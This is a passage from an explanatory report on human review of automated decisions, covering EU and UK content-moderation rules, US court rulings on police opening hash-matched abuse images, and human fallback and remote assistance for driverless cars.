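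The final version, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), accepts that even choosing which content to show someone could be such a decision if it had serious consequences. Removing an account that provides someone's income is a much clearer example than removing a comment.

No court or regulator appears to have settled the meaning of Article 20(6). In January 2026 Arimont asked the Commission how it enforces the provision. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, has been investigating X's complaint system since November 2025, but the questions it announced are whether people can appeal and whether the system is easy to use. It is also unclear whether users can sue the largest platforms for breaking the DSA (Peers, 2026).

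On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Within four months, Meta must let users who challenge a decision explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files, according to *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). A user could then submit proof that a hacked page belongs to them, for example, but the reported commitments do not specify who will read the evidence. The Commission told Ströbele Romero (*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026) that accepting the commitments did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting.

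### Terrorist content and the British codes

EU law requires human checks earlier in the process when platforms use automated tools to look for terrorist content. Under a regulation that has applied since June 2022, a national authority can require a platform exposed to such content to take measures against it. Automated tools are optional, but a platform that uses them must have safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification, to avoid removing other material. The regulation does not explicitly require a person to verify every removal.

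Whether material counts as terrorist content often depends on context. The regulation excludes material published for education, journalism, art or research, so the same footage can be terrorist content on one account and lawful reporting on another. Hash matching cannot distinguish between these uses because the file's hash is the same in both.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 leaves much of the detail to codes of practice from the regulator, Ofcom. Codes in force since March 2025 recommend that certain services scan for known child abuse images and have moderators review an appropriate proportion of the matches. This is closer to supervising the system than to reviewing every case. A service that follows the codes counts as complying with the related duties, but it can instead take other measures that meet the Act's requirements.

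### Context and the risk of over-removal

Classifiers make mistakes when the meaning of a post depends on who is speaking and why. Someone may quote a racist insult to complain about it, or praise a dictator as a joke. Classifiers can also misapply simpler rules. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's nude picture even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The photographer took the case to Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. A three-month delay would make restoring a news post almost useless.

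Thomas Hughes, who runs the Appeals Centre, linked many moderation failures to weak review of context and a lack of language expertise, according to Courthouse News. He also described users who replace letters in slurs with symbols to get past filters, so moderation that misses context leaves harmful posts up as well as taking harmless ones down.

In the spring of 2020 the pandemic left YouTube with fewer moderators at work, and the company let software remove more videos without review. It removed about 11 million videos in the second quarter, around twice as many as usual, and reinstated about 160,000 after appeals, compared with about 41,000 in the quarter before. This is only a rough test of the effect of having fewer reviewers, because YouTube had also deliberately lowered its threshold for removal, accepting more mistakes to avoid leaving harmful videos up. Today's models also handle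 context much better than those used in 2020.

Platforms also have commercial and legal reasons to remove posts they are unsure about. A platform can become liable for illegal content it knowingly leaves up, whereas wrongly removing one post usually does it almost no harm. As with an insurer's wrongful denials, the harm falls on other people, in this case the speaker and everyone who would have read the post. Human rights bodies, including the United Nations expert on freedom of expression, have therefore called for human review of moderation decisions.

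### Deadlines and moderators' health

The law sometimes demands a decision within hours, which pushes platforms towards automation:

| Rule | Who can start the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | A national authority, with a removal order | 1 hour |
| India's IT rules, as amended in February 2026 | A court or the government | 3 hours |
| The same Indian rules | A person shown nude or in a sexual act | 2 hours |
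| US Take It Down Act | A person shown in intimate images published without consent | 48 hours |

The one-hour limit threatens human judgement less than it seems to, because an official has already decided that the content is illegal and the platform mostly has to find it and take it down. Requests from individuals are harder because the platform has to judge whether they are genuine. Two hours is a short time for that when requests can arrive at any time of day and in any of India's languages.

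Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to act on removal requests under the US Take It Down Act. That is enough time for a person to review each request if the platform employs enough reviewers. But the Act protects platforms that remove content in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, and does not give the person who posted it a right to appeal. A platform short of reviewers can therefore grant every plausible request. The strongest reason for the rule is that an intimate image can spread widely in a day, and removing it and restoring it later does much less harm than leaving it up.

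People who review this material can also be harmed by it. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence et al., 2024) found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter of the 213 moderators it surveyed. Those who saw distressing content more often tended to be more distressed, which is consistent with the work causing the distress, though the survey cannot prove that it did. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. They had volunteered for assessment during a lawsuit over their working conditions, so the diagnoses do not show how common the disorder is among moderators generally. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a similar case in the United States, without admitting wrongdoing.

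Griffin and Stallman point out that platforms outsource most moderation to countries with lower wages and weaker protections, and that the DSA has almost no rules on moderators' pay, training or conditions. Requiring human review of every complaint could therefore mean more people quickly doing work that harms them. Matching software reduces the harm because, after one person has judged a violent video, it can remove thousands of copies without anyone having to watch them. Smaller quotas and better psychological support would also help, but platforms would have to pay for them.

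### Language models in place of moderators

Platforms are now using AI for more of their moderation work. In August 2025 TikTok told hundreds of moderators in Britain that their jobs were at risk as it relied more on AI and moved work to other offices. Meta wrote in March 2026 that it was starting to use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025) compared how well language models and trained people classified 1,500 videos that advertisers might want to avoid. The study was done for the advertising company Zefr. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, the best models scored 0.91 and the people scored 0.98, but the people cost more than 30 times as much as some of the models. The models often made mistakes by relying on a word or picture without taking its context into account. They date from 2025 or earlier, so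 the gap may since have narrowed or closed. Sorting videos into advertisers' categories is also simpler than deciding whether a post is satire or incitement.

A language model could help someone who appeals more than an ordinary classifier could, by reading the user's explanation and identifying the disputed rule. But it is a poor independent check if the platform uses the same model for both the removal and the appeal. Meta also plans to use AI to help estimate prevalence. If the models that enforce the rules and the models that measure the results misread the same posts, the errors will not appear in the published figures.

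### Mistaken account bans

An account ban is the most serious ordinary moderation decision, since it can cut someone off from friends, photographs and customers. Platforms have mistakenly banned users in several waves since 2025. In May 2025, Pinterest admitted that an internal error had caused wrongful deactivations, and in June Meta blamed a technical error for suspensions of Facebook groups. That summer, people told the BBC that Instagram had banned them after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored some of these accounts after journalists contacted it.

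Complaints of unjustified restrictions have continued. Ströbele Romero reports that Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, recorded more than 700 across Europe in 2026. That figure counts only people who contacted one organisation, so it doesn't measure how often bans are wrong. Meta reported that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. A fault like this can affect many people at once and fill the appeals queue when the software is least reliable.

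Outside review does little for users whose accounts are suspended. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but by March 2026 it had been able to examine the relevant content in fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those cases. In most of the others, platforms could not or would not send the post that led to the suspension. The centre then rules for the user by default, but its decisions are not binding, so the platform can leave the account closed.

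## Reports of child sexual abuse images to US police

Platforms use matching software to find images of child sexual abuse. In the United States, a match leads to a report that can reach the police, and what officers may do next can depend on whether a company employee has opened the file. This is because the Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a judge's warrant before a search, and courts disagree about whether an officer needs one to open a file that only software has checked.

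### How a report reaches the police

Judge Pan (2026), in *United States v. Johnson*, a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., describes how the process works at Google:

1. A trained reviewer looks at a file and classifies it as child sexual abuse material (CSAM).
2. Google calculates the file's hash, its digital fingerprint, and adds the hash to a database.
3. Software compares the hashes of files that users upload with those in the database.
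4. If it finds a match, Google removes the file and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. Sometimes an employee opens the file first, and sometimes the software sends the report without anyone looking.
5. NCMEC makes the report available to the appropriate police force, usually with the files attached.

American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but they have no general duty to search for it. Such a duty could make prosecution harder, because a company that scanned on the government's orders might count as the government's agent. The Fourth Amendment, which does not restrict private companies, would then apply, and defendants could challenge the scan. In *United States v. Blocker*, a case about files on Dropbox, Judge Easterbrook (2026) thought the company's search looked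 private because the company had its own interest in keeping its service free of such material. PPSA (2026), a privacy group, objects that the government still coerces the reporting.

Google sent NCMEC 547,875 reports in 2020. NCMEC received about 20.5 million reports from all companies in 2024. The share of reported files that a person viewed varies widely in court records. In one case, Yahoo staff viewed all 241 files they reported, and Google staff viewed three of four. In another, Google staff viewed 31 of 156, and in Johnson's case they viewed none of about 220. These figures come from cases that defendants chose to fight, so they are not a reliable guide to the usual share.

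### The private search doctrine

Under the *private search doctrine*, police without a warrant may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they may not go beyond it. The Supreme Court set out the limits in two cases about parcels.

In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), staff at a delivery company opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called a federal drug agent. The agent did not need a warrant to look inside, because he was virtually certain to find nothing significant beyond what the staff had already found. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a shipment of films went to the wrong recipient, who read the explicit descriptions on the boxes, tried unsuccessfully to view a film by holding it up to the light, and called the FBI. Agents then projected the films, which went beyond the private search because nobody had watched the films before.

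An officer who opens a file that a Google employee has already viewed is in the same position as the drug agent. If software has only compared hashes, it is less clear which case applies.

### Whether a hash match counts as seeing the file

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, considered email attachments that matched images Google staff had classified earlier. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments. An officer opened them without a warrant, then described them in detail when applying to search Wilson's email account and home. The court held that the officer had needed a warrant to open them. According to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment*, the "critical fact" for the court was that no Google employee had viewed the images first. Wilson also faced state charges,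 and EFF, a digital rights group, notes that a California appeals court had already reached the opposite conclusion about the same search.

In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit sided with the Ninth Circuit. It reasoned that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so an employee who once viewed someone else's copy of an image had not searched Maher's. The Fourth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Lowers* (March 2026), where Judge Thacker compared a digital file to a sealed envelope, which police may not open without a warrant however sure they are of its contents.

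The Fifth and Sixth Circuits held in 2018 and 2020 that police need no warrant after an exact match, because matching is so accurate that they learn nothing new by opening the file. The Eleventh Circuit joined them in July 2026. Judge Newsom's opinion in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) cites an estimate that two different files have less than a one in a billion chance of sharing a hash. He reasons that the software merely saves one employee from having to confirm what another has already decided. He also rejects other courts' comparison of a hash to the descriptions on the film boxes, because software calculates a hash from the image data itself.

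The main disagreement is over what the officer must already know. Newsom considers it enough that a person has established that the same file is illegal. The Ninth Circuit also considered what the officer learned about the child and the acts shown. These details can help identify a victim, so it is hard to argue that opening the file reveals nothing significant. But the drug agent in *Jacobsen* also examined the package more closely than the delivery staff had, and the Supreme Court allowed it.

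Newsom is probably right that a computer comparing hashes makes fewer mistakes than a person comparing pictures. Under the threshold formula, a second look would not be worthwhile just to check that two files are the same. But a match identifies an illegal image only if the employee who first classified the original was right, and every later match repeats that employee's mistakes. Thacker notes that the court had no evidence of how accurate Google's reviewers are.

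Newsom's argument also applies only to exact matches. Any change to a file changes its ordinary hash, so a slightly edited copy would not match. Google therefore also uses software that recognises modified versions of known videos, and longer videos that contain part of one. It found Johnson's files this way. Pan knew of no court that had applied the private search doctrine to inexact matches, and her court left the question open.

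### What the split means for an investigation

By December 2026, the position in the federal appeals courts was as follows:

| Circuit | States include | May police open an exact match that no employee has viewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | Texas | Yes |
| Sixth | Ohio, Michigan | Yes |
| Eleventh | Florida, Georgia | Yes |
| Second | New York | Only with a warrant |
| Fourth | Virginia, North Carolina | Only with a warrant |
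| Ninth | California, Washington | Only with a warrant |
| D.C. | None (Washington, D.C.) | Undecided |
| Seventh | Illinois, Wisconsin | Undecided, but a user's agreement to terms of service can count as consent |

The entry for the Seventh Circuit comes from Easterbrook's ruling that Blocker consented to inspection and disclosure by accepting Dropbox's terms. Thacker rejects a similar argument, writing that hotel guests know housekeeping will come in but do not expect the police to search the room. State courts add to the confusion. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court allowed officers to open a file that Snapchat's matching software had flagged.

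The company states in its report whether an employee opened each file. If so, officers can generally open it at once. If not, it is safer to apply for a warrant first. Lexipol, a police training company, recommends doing so even though some courts do not require it. Officers then typically need further warrants to search the user's account and home.

A match should usually be enough to get the first warrant. The Second Circuit thought it "may well" provide probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. But applying takes time, and a judge may refuse. The detective in Johnson's case applied for a warrant after opening a few files. The magistrate agreed that he had probable cause but refused to sign because he thought no warrant was necessary.

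Courts often allow the evidence even when officers skip the warrant. In Johnson's case, the court allowed it because the detective had relied in good faith on the magistrate. In *Lowers*, the court found the link between the unlawful search and the later evidence too remote to exclude that evidence. In *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (Law.co, 2026), an August 2026 case from Wisconsin, the Seventh Circuit upheld a warrant to search a man's home because the application was strong enough without the agent's descriptions of the images.

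But prosecutors sometimes lose. In *U.S. v. Holmes* (Justia, 2024), an FBI agent viewed two images that Facebook had reported. The Ninth Circuit reversed a decision that had let prosecutors use the defendant's statements and the images on his phone.

The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement over hash matches. The Wisconsin defendant asked it to, and the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) shows that the justices were due to consider his petition on 28 September. In June, the court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police carry out a search when they obtain a phone user's location data from Google. That case did not involve matching, but it may weaken the argument that people give up their privacy by using an online service. Blocker's lawyers rely on *Chatrie* in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2026), which asks the court to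 review the ruling on Dropbox's terms.

### New images and AI-generated material

Hashes can find only copies of images that someone has already classified. Companies use AI classifiers to find new images. Even Newsom's argument does not cover these, because no employee has seen the same file before. His court expressly left open whether a private search must involve a person.

Classifiers also need human review because illegal images, like fraud, are rare. Suppose a classifier scans 1 billion new images, of which 1,000 are illegal. If it detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest, it produces 900 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Reporting them all would send police the family photographs of tens of thousands of innocent people. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each alert could check them all in about 280 hours. In the process Newsom describes, a Google employee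 examines a suspicious file that matches nothing in the database and can add its hash if it is illegal, after which further copies may not get human review.

Generative AI makes this harder because it can produce any number of new images that match no known image. NCMEC received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than 400,000 in the first half of 2025. The increase is a poor measure of how many such images are in circulation, because most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which was checking data it had collected to train AI.

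Reviewers now also have to consider whether an image shows a real child, who may need help, but they may be unable to tell. This distinction can determine whether there is a crime to prosecute. *7th Circuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports an August ruling that the government could not prosecute a man for possessing AI-generated abuse material at home, because Supreme Court precedent protects the private possession of obscene material. That protection does not cover images of real children.

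### The EU's rules on voluntary scanning

In the EU, the legal difficulty starts with the scanning itself, because privacy law generally forbids companies to scan private messages without users' consent. A temporary 2021 regulation let email and messaging services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse without that consent. They had to ensure human oversight of the scanning and, where necessary, human intervention. If the software flagged an image that nobody had previously identified as abuse, or a message that looked like an adult grooming a child, a person had to confirm it before the company reported it.

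The EU thus required review before action for uncertain cases but not for matches with known images. The American courts that require a warrant make no such exception for matches, because even a perfect match does not mean that anyone has opened the file. The EU extended its regulation once, to 3 April 2026. Scanning private messages after that date requires a further extension or a permanent law, which the European Commission first proposed in 2022.

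### Speed, mistakes and the burden on reviewers

Delay matters because someone who collects known images may also be abusing a child. Matches with known images led police to Braun, and after a search of his home, prosecutors charged him with producing new ones. Police can act without a warrant in an emergency, but they may not recognise the emergency if they cannot open the file.

Even so, the warrant was not the main cause of delay in *Lowers*. Google filed its report within days of the upload in September 2019. NCMEC sent it to the wrong county, where it stayed for about half a year, and a detective in the right city did not open any files until May 2020. She then opened at least three that nobody had viewed, although she could probably have avoided the constitutional problem by starting with the 31 that Google staff had opened. A few more days for a warrant would have made little difference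 in this case, but could matter more in a busy unit that has to decide which of hundreds of reports to investigate first.

Opening the files would not have prevented the investigation's other mistake. A match can show that a file is illegal but not who uploaded it. Police traced the upload to a family home, seized ten devices and found nothing illegal on them. The adult son who later confessed had moved out.

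Human review can also fail to prevent a false accusation. In 2022 The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company reported him. Google said its reviewers had seen no sign of a rash. The reviewers had not seen the doctor's request, which would have explained the pictures. Police cleared the father, but Google would not restore his account.

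Companies could remove most of the warrant problem by having an employee open every file before reporting it. If each of Google's reports in 2020 had contained about 12 files, as Johnson's did on average, and a reviewer had spent 30 seconds on each file, the work would have taken about 30 people working full time for a year. Google could easily afford that, although long videos would add to the time. The more serious problem is that this kind of work can damage moderators' mental health. With exact matches, reviewers would be looking at images that a colleague had already judged illegal, mainly so that the police could open them sooner.

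## Driverless cars: remote assistance and takeover by a driver

A car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in the ten seconds a reviewer might spend on a reported image, so nobody can approve its steering and braking in advance. Human involvement in automated driving depends instead on who acts as the *fallback*, that is, who handles situations the software cannot.

### Who acts as the fallback

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into levels. Three of them differ mainly in the fallback:

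| Fallback | SAE level | What the person must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver who watches constantly | 2 | Notice mistakes and correct them at once | Tesla's Full Self-Driving in a private car |
| A driver who takes over when asked | 3 | Stay available, without watching the road | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
| Nobody in the car | 4 | Nothing, because the car must stop safely by itself | Waymo's driverless taxis |

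A car's automation level depends on what its maker designed it to do, regardless of who is inside. The *Order to Adopt*, the text of new regulations from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, counts a prototype as an autonomous vehicle even with a test driver at the wheel. In practice, that test driver does the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car, watching a machine that seldom needs help.

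Many cars now monitor drivers for signs of inattention. A camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, and sensors in the steering wheel detect hands. The camera can show that drivers are facing the road but not that they are thinking about it. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers Level 2 systems, requires a car to warn drivers who look away from the road for more than about five seconds. If they ignore the warnings, the car must eventually stop.

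### The UN rule for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, lets a Level 3 car keep its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. It originally limited these cars to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023. The handover works as follows:

1. The car checks that the driver is in the seat, wearing a belt and available. It needs at least two signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as a blink or a deliberate movement of the head. Without them it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warnings it asks the driver to take over.
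2. The car also issues a takeover request if it has a fault or is about to leave the kind of road it can handle. The request must become more insistent within four seconds.
3. The car keeps driving while it waits, normally for at least ten seconds.
4. If the driver still has not responded, the car switches on its hazard lights, slows down gently and stops.

The car must deal with sudden dangers itself. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

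Most people can take hold of the wheel within ten seconds. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. But many of these experiments presented an urgent hazard, which makes people hurry. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers in a motorway simulator with no urgent hazard. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked.

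Some drivers would therefore miss a ten-second limit, which is why the regulation requires an automatic stop. Takeover time also measures only how quickly a driver resumes control. Someone who has just stopped watching a film may take the wheel in three seconds without knowing whether there is a lorry in the next lane.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a prototype from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel to supervise the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds:

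| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | The software kept changing its classification of her, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent but held back from acting for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down |

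Uber had programmed the one-second pause to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while the software was driving. In effect, Uber accepted more failures to brake for real hazards in exchange for less unnecessary braking, and relied on the safety driver to step in when the car failed to brake.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for most of the six seconds before the impact and looked up about a second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard.

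The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and having no adequate way to counter their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but managers rarely checked the footage. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company.

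The crash is an extreme case of a general problem with supervision. As the software improves, the supervisor has to intervene less often and finds it harder to stay alert for the times when intervention is needed.

### How a remote assistance request works

A car with nobody in it can't hand over to a driver, so it asks someone elsewhere. In early 2026 Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, and six other companies described this *remote assistance* in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, a request goes through these steps:

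1. The car meets a scene it is unsure about, such as a blocked lane. It may stop, slow down or carry on while it waits.
2. It sends a question and a view of its surroundings.
3. Software passes the question to an available worker, called an agent, who has a certificate for that type of request.
4. The agent answers the question or suggests a path. This takes a matter of seconds on average.
5. The car compares the answer with what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one example, a car put off following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride across it.

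The agent then returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car. Waymo's agents therefore review only the exceptions a car sends them, rather than supervising it as a safety driver does. Waymo also says in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers.

Other companies use variations on this approach. A Motional car, for example, can propose its own plan, which the agent approves or replaces. Agents also help after crashes. When a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reports.

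### Remote driving and the delay in the connection

In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a remote connection. Under California's regulations, a remote driver performs at least part of the driving in real time, whereas a remote assistant gives the car advice or a new goal.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may take direct control of a car. They do so as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph, for example to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that lets certain agents prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo does not regard this as remote driving, and as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

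The difference between remote driving and remote assistance matters because every connection has a delay, known as *latency*. With remote assistance, the car brakes by itself if a child steps into the road. A remote driver has to see the child on video and send a command to brake. If the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, it adds half a second to the driver's reaction time. In that half second the car travels about seven metres at 50 km/h, or about two metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph (16 km/h).

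*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance. The report criticises Waymo because messages take about 250 milliseconds to travel between its cars and its agents abroad, compared with 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States. The extra tenth of a second is short compared with the seconds an agent needs to read and answer a question, but any delay can make an answer out of date. For example, if a school bus switches on its red lights just after the car sends the image, the car has to notice the change itself.

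The companies say their cars will stop safely or pull over if the connection fails. Markey's office replies that this assumes a car can find a safe place without help. A planned stop can also cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for state legislators.

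### What companies disclose about their remote staff

Markey asked each company how often its cars request help and how often the answer changes what the car does. All seven refused to give a rate, and several called it confidential. Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor guide to its software, because the cars settle most questions themselves. That objection is reasonable for the number of requests, but it doesn't apply to the second figure, which would separate routine checks from cases where the person changed what the car did.

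Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at driving around such obstacles, but it doesn't show whether remote interactions have become less frequent overall.

The companies were more open about where their staff work and, in some cases, about delays:

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the car? | One-way delay |
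|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | Usually 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
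| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 ms |

Waymo says it has about 70 agents on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. A US team handles the most complex work, such as responding to collisions. The agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence and receive training in American road rules. Markey's office considers this inadequate because these agents have not passed an American driving test.

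Waymo would not disclose how many cars each agent serves. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts its fleet at 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent if every car is on the road.

It is hard to say whether 43 is too many. *SB 1246* (Assembly Committee on Transportation, 2026), an analysis of a Californian bill, cites a study by Bogg and Birrell in which one person could effectively supervise five to seven automated cars, and up to nine for short periods. With only three cars, supervisors started to mistake normal driving for problems and intervened unnecessarily. However, the study tested people who watched cars continuously, and Waymo's agents do not. The number of agents Waymo needs depends on how often the cars request help and how long each response takes, so nobody outside the company can work it out without the request rate.

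Shift lengths and breaks also vary between companies. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks. May Mobility's remote staff work shifts of under eight hours and must take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car may ask a human agent to confirm that it should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

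Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services, a more detailed account on 30 January. At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, and remote assistance agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions because they were waiting for agents to address their requests. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 p.m.

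The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during those 11 hours. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest, which would be at most 64. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

Less than three weeks later, Waymo described remote assistance in a letter to Markey as a helpful extra safeguard for a car that may be able to proceed anyway. At some dark junctions, remote assistance had worked more like review before action, because a car did not move without an answer. Hundreds of cars needed the same kind of answer at once from agents who also served other cities, so requests came in faster than the agents could answer them.

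*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, delaying its arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew heading to a fire. In seven incidents, Waymo cars obstructed public transport.

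Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching a person. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

The city acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of stalled cars from those of the power cut in its records. It also thinks the records undercount the incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency. At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its written account, Waymo mentions two cars that emergency crews had to move, while the city documented at least four.

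Some robotaxis have blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order. That is difficult if remote agents handle each car's request separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context so that they send fewer requests. In effect, it has dealt with the queue by reducing human review. This may well be the right choice, since its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But Waymo has not disclosed how often an agent's answer stopped a car from making a mistake, which one would need to know to be sure.

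### The school bus in Austin

In Texas, drivers in both directions must normally stop for a school bus that is picking up children with its red lights flashing. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about an empty Waymo car that was travelling towards such a bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026.

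The car stopped, as the law required, and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's two stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

In this case, human review made the result worse. The car had correctly stopped and its software had requested help with a fact it could not determine confidently, but the person who responded got the fact wrong. Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path blocked by a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it is much harder for it to reject the answer to a question that its software could not resolve confidently.

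Markey's office also questioned whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Given the agent's location, an overseas posting is unlikely to explain the answer, and Waymo's typical delay to its American centres is only about 150 milliseconds. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No". The remedy would depend on the cause, such as a tired agent, a poor image or a badly designed screen.

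The wrong answer does not explain every case. Austin's school district had reported several such incidents since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that incidents continued after the recall, including one on 25 March that the NTSB is also examining. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expects the final report to take one to two years.

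### Which rules require approval by a person

Few rules require a person to approve what an automated car does. Most require only that somebody be available to take over, oversee the trip or answer a call:

| Rule | Person involved | Must that person approve a manoeuvre? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Driver in the car | No, but the driver must take over when asked |
| California's 2026 regulations | Remote staff | No, but emergency services must be able to reach them within 30 seconds |
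| Germany's 2021 law | Technical supervisor | Yes, for certain manoeuvres the car cannot lawfully make on its own |
| UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Licensed operator, if nobody in the car is in charge | No, but the operator must oversee the trip |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Depends on the car's design | No |

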